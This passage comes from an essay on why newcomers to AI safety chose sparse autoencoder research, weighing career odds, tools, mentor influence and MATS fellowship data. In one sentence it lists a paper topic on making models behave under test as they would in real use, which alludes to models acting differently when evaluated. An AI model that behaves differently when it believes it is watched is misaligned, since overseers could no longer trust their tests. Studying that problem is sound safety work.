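| Safety value if it succeeds | 1 | 20 |
| Expected safety value | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Chance of a research job after success | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a research job after failure | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a research job | 48% | 24% |

The last row combines the ones above it. For the SAE project, it is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. For the detector, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

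A funder who looks at expected safety value should prefer the detector by almost three to one. A funder with ten fellows could also spread the risk, since if their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten small SAE improvements may be worth much less than ten times the value of one, because some of the fellows will probably find the same thing.

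The beginner has only one attempt, and the SAE project doubles their chance of a job. That can decide which project to choose even for someone who cares only about safety. Let V be the safety value of the career that would follow from the job. The SAE project is then worth 0.7 + 0.48V and the detector 2.0 + 0.24V. The two are equal when V is about 5.4, so the SAE project is the better choice for a beginner who expects their career to be worth more than that.

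If the number of jobs is fixed, the funder has little reason to count V, because someone else will take the job this beginner misses. But if employers can't fill jobs because too few people are qualified, the funder should count V too, and the disagreement shrinks.

The funder could also change the beginner's incentives. If a careful but failed attempt at the detector gave a 47% chance of a job instead of 20%, the beginner's overall chance would be about 48% with either project. Employers would have to judge how well someone had worked on a problem they hadn't solved, which is harder than reading a list of publications.

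The example also shows why a person's choice doesn't reveal their motive. In 2023, an optimist might have valued a successful SAE project at 5 instead of 1, because it could have been a step towards solving superposition. Its expected value would then have been 3.5, and the careerist, the altruist and the funder would all have chosen it. To tell their motives apart, we have to look at what happened when circumstances changed.

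### Which came first, the tools or the interest?

The tools arrived too late to have started the trend. Conjecture's toy experiment and the first replications came before both ARENA's SAE exercises and SAELens. Anthropic's early work did too. In his 2023 essay, Segerie criticised the company's use of dictionary learning, based on updates it had published in May and July.

The early work was not hard to start, though. Small open models and TransformerLens already existed, and one graphics card was enough to train an SAE. So the dates rule out only the claim that the SAE exercises and SAELens created the interest. People may still have taken up SAEs early because the method required few resources.

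Ease is a more plausible explanation for what came next. The number of SAE papers on the MATS lists jumped with the summer 2024 cohort, just after Bloom had released his SAEs and software. But by then Anthropic's results had also become widely known, and Nanda was recruiting mainly for SAE projects. The tools also came about partly because people were already interested in SAEs, and they then increased that interest.

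### The same bet without beginners' tools

Large AI companies invested heavily in SAEs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind did for *Gemma Scope*. Their investment is good evidence that experienced researchers thought SAEs might matter, because these companies didn't need the free notebooks and rented graphics cards that made SAEs convenient for beginners.

Newcomers didn't have to think success was likely. Nanda told Wiblin that he had once seen interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal", but by 2025 saw it as a high chance of something moderately important. SAEs thus offered newcomers an unusual combination of a long-shot goal, of the kind Wentworth says people avoid, and individual projects that could produce a paper even if no one reached that goal.

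Some outsiders were persuaded too. By the time Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed his own essay, he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs, though he still saw big problems with them and hadn't changed his mind about the field's priorities. He had no SAE project to defend and had publicly argued against the whole research programme, so his change of view is hard to attribute to ease or career interest.

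Still, the companies' decisions are weaker evidence than the sums of money suggest. They didn't decide independently, since a small group of people moved between them, read one another's drafts and mentored the same fellows. In a discussion under *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, one commenter argued that before a method has clear practical results, a laboratory's choices depend a lot on chance, including what appeals to the research leaders and whether good people who are keen on the topic are available. A large company may also favor a method for convenience, because it has clear scores and improves with more computing power.

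Three leading companies were paying for sparse autoencoder research, so even a newcomer who knew very little could reasonably have thought the topic important. But the companies' belief in its importance doesn't establish that newcomers shared it.

### Whether other easy topics drew as many people

If ease alone explained people's choices, equally easy topics should have drawn similar numbers of people. The best test would be to count later research projects on the topic of each ARENA exercise set, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

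In a rougher comparison using the MATS lists, all the growth in mechanistic interpretability papers between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 was in SAE research, even though ARENA's exercises and TransformerLens also made it easy to start on circuits or modular addition. Linear probes are even harder to reconcile with the idea that people chose projects because they were easy, since a newcomer looking for the least work should have chosen them.

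People may have wanted a topic where they could easily find something new, rather than one that was merely easy to start. By 2024, a newcomer could reproduce the modular addition result in a few days, but another reproduction wouldn't have been worth publishing. Nanda told Wiblin that some people were still interpreting small algorithmic tasks, which had been popular three years earlier, and that he no longer found this very productive. SAEs had good tools, and the basic questions about them were still open. A fair comparison would need another topic that was as easy and as new, and there may not have been one.

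This version of the ease explanation is more plausible, but it overlaps with the others because open questions attract both people who want publications and people who think the answers matter.

Ease is a better explanation for why people chose interpretability over the rest of AI safety. Segerie's figures and Nanda's remarks both fit this, and newer areas such as AI control had much less material for beginners. But fascination is a rival explanation, since some people would probably have studied the inside of a language model even with poor tools and no prospect of a job.

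### What happened when mentors lost interest

In 2025, leading researchers lost confidence in SAEs while the free tools kept improving, which should help show whether newcomers chose SAE projects because they were easy or because they seemed important. If newcomers had come for the tools, people should have kept joining despite the researchers' doubts.

Two of the three mentors behind most of the MATS papers on SAEs have clearly turned to other work. Nanda announced his change of interests in *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*. On his MATS page (*Lee Sharkey*), Sharkey asks for projects informed by parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations.

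Nanda's publications seem to have followed. ML Anthology's page *Nanda, Neel* lists papers at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, on how models reason step by step, how they plan ahead, and how to make them behave under test as they would in real use. At ICML the year before, he had co-authored a sceptical study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* These titles show the direction but not the rate of decline, and papers appear long after researchers choose their topics.

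This is what we would expect if newcomers mostly worked on what their mentors wanted. It fits almost as well with newcomers choosing projects they thought were important, because the mentors changed their minds after seeing disappointing results, and newcomers could read the same results. It fits poorly with newcomers choosing projects because they were easy, at least inside the fellowship, but MATS fellows were never free to choose projects just because the tools made them easy. Nanda told applicants in August 2025 that he was open to any topic that showed research skill but would be more excited about ones that matched his interests, so an applicant who still loved SAEs had a good reason to write about something else.

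People with no mentor to please would be a better test, but there is little evidence about them. Researchers outside these streams continued to publish on SAEs. They may have stayed because the tools were free, or because they still thought SAEs were good for discovering unknown concepts, as some established researchers did. Nobody seems to have counted newcomers' independent projects year by year.

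According to MATS, applicants for empirical research in its 2026 process who pass the first assessments apply to particular research streams and rank them. These rankings record what applicants want to work on before any mentor has accepted them. If MATS has similar records from 2023 to 2025, they could show whether applicants' interest in SAEs fell before, after or at the same time as their mentors' interest.

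### What people said about their reasons

Nobody seems to have published a survey of why newcomers chose SAEs. ARENA asked its participants which part of the course they liked best, and MATS asked its scholars about their careers, but neither published people's reasons for choosing a research topic.

The closest evidence is MATS's finding that most scholars in winter 2023–24 saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Fewer named it at the end of the programme than at the start, whereas the number had risen the previous summer. MATS thought this was because the winter scholars had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish, and this matched what its staff had seen.

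Nanda's stream turned to SAEs that same winter, so scholars may have welcomed a topic that led quickly to papers. But the finding covers every topic at MATS, including ones with no free tools, and a scholar who worried about publications could still have chosen a project for other reasons.

The programme's structure added to the pressure to get results quickly. Scholars had ten weeks in Berkeley, and 42 of them applied for money to continue from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded 30. MATS chose who could stay for the extension based partly on mentors' endorsements and outside funding, so scholars with an ambitious but half-finished idea had to convince more people than those who already had a result.

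Pay probably didn't draw most of them. When MATS surveyed alumni of earlier programmes, 35% said they would have taken part without pay. MATS noted that it could not hear from people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

MATS did not collect scholars' reasons for choosing their projects, and those reasons would have needed careful reading anyway. MATS required research plans, so every scholar had an explanation of their project's importance ready, whatever had first attracted them to it. Wentworth would go further and treat most such explanations as rationalisations. But if he discounts every sincere statement that a project matters, only researchers' behaviour could count against his theory, for example if they gave up an easy topic once they stopped believing it was important.

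Few people have described their choices at length. One who did, lukaemon, mentioned the limits of a home graphics card before anything about safety. *The Field at a Glance* (2026) is a more recent account by a newcomer choosing a direction in interpretability. The writer decided to study whether people can trust the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and gave three reasons: the work connects directly to safety, they could run concrete experiments on existing models, and the problem is urgent because future models may stop reasoning in English.

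The first and third of these are about importance, and the second is about ease. The writer also considered SAEs and judged them strong for finding unexpected things but weak when a researcher already knows what to look for. The writer says these views drew heavily on Nanda's writing, along with their own reading and conversations with professors at Yale. Nanda therefore influenced someone who doesn't mention having him as a mentor, both on which problems mattered and on which ones a beginner could hope to solve.
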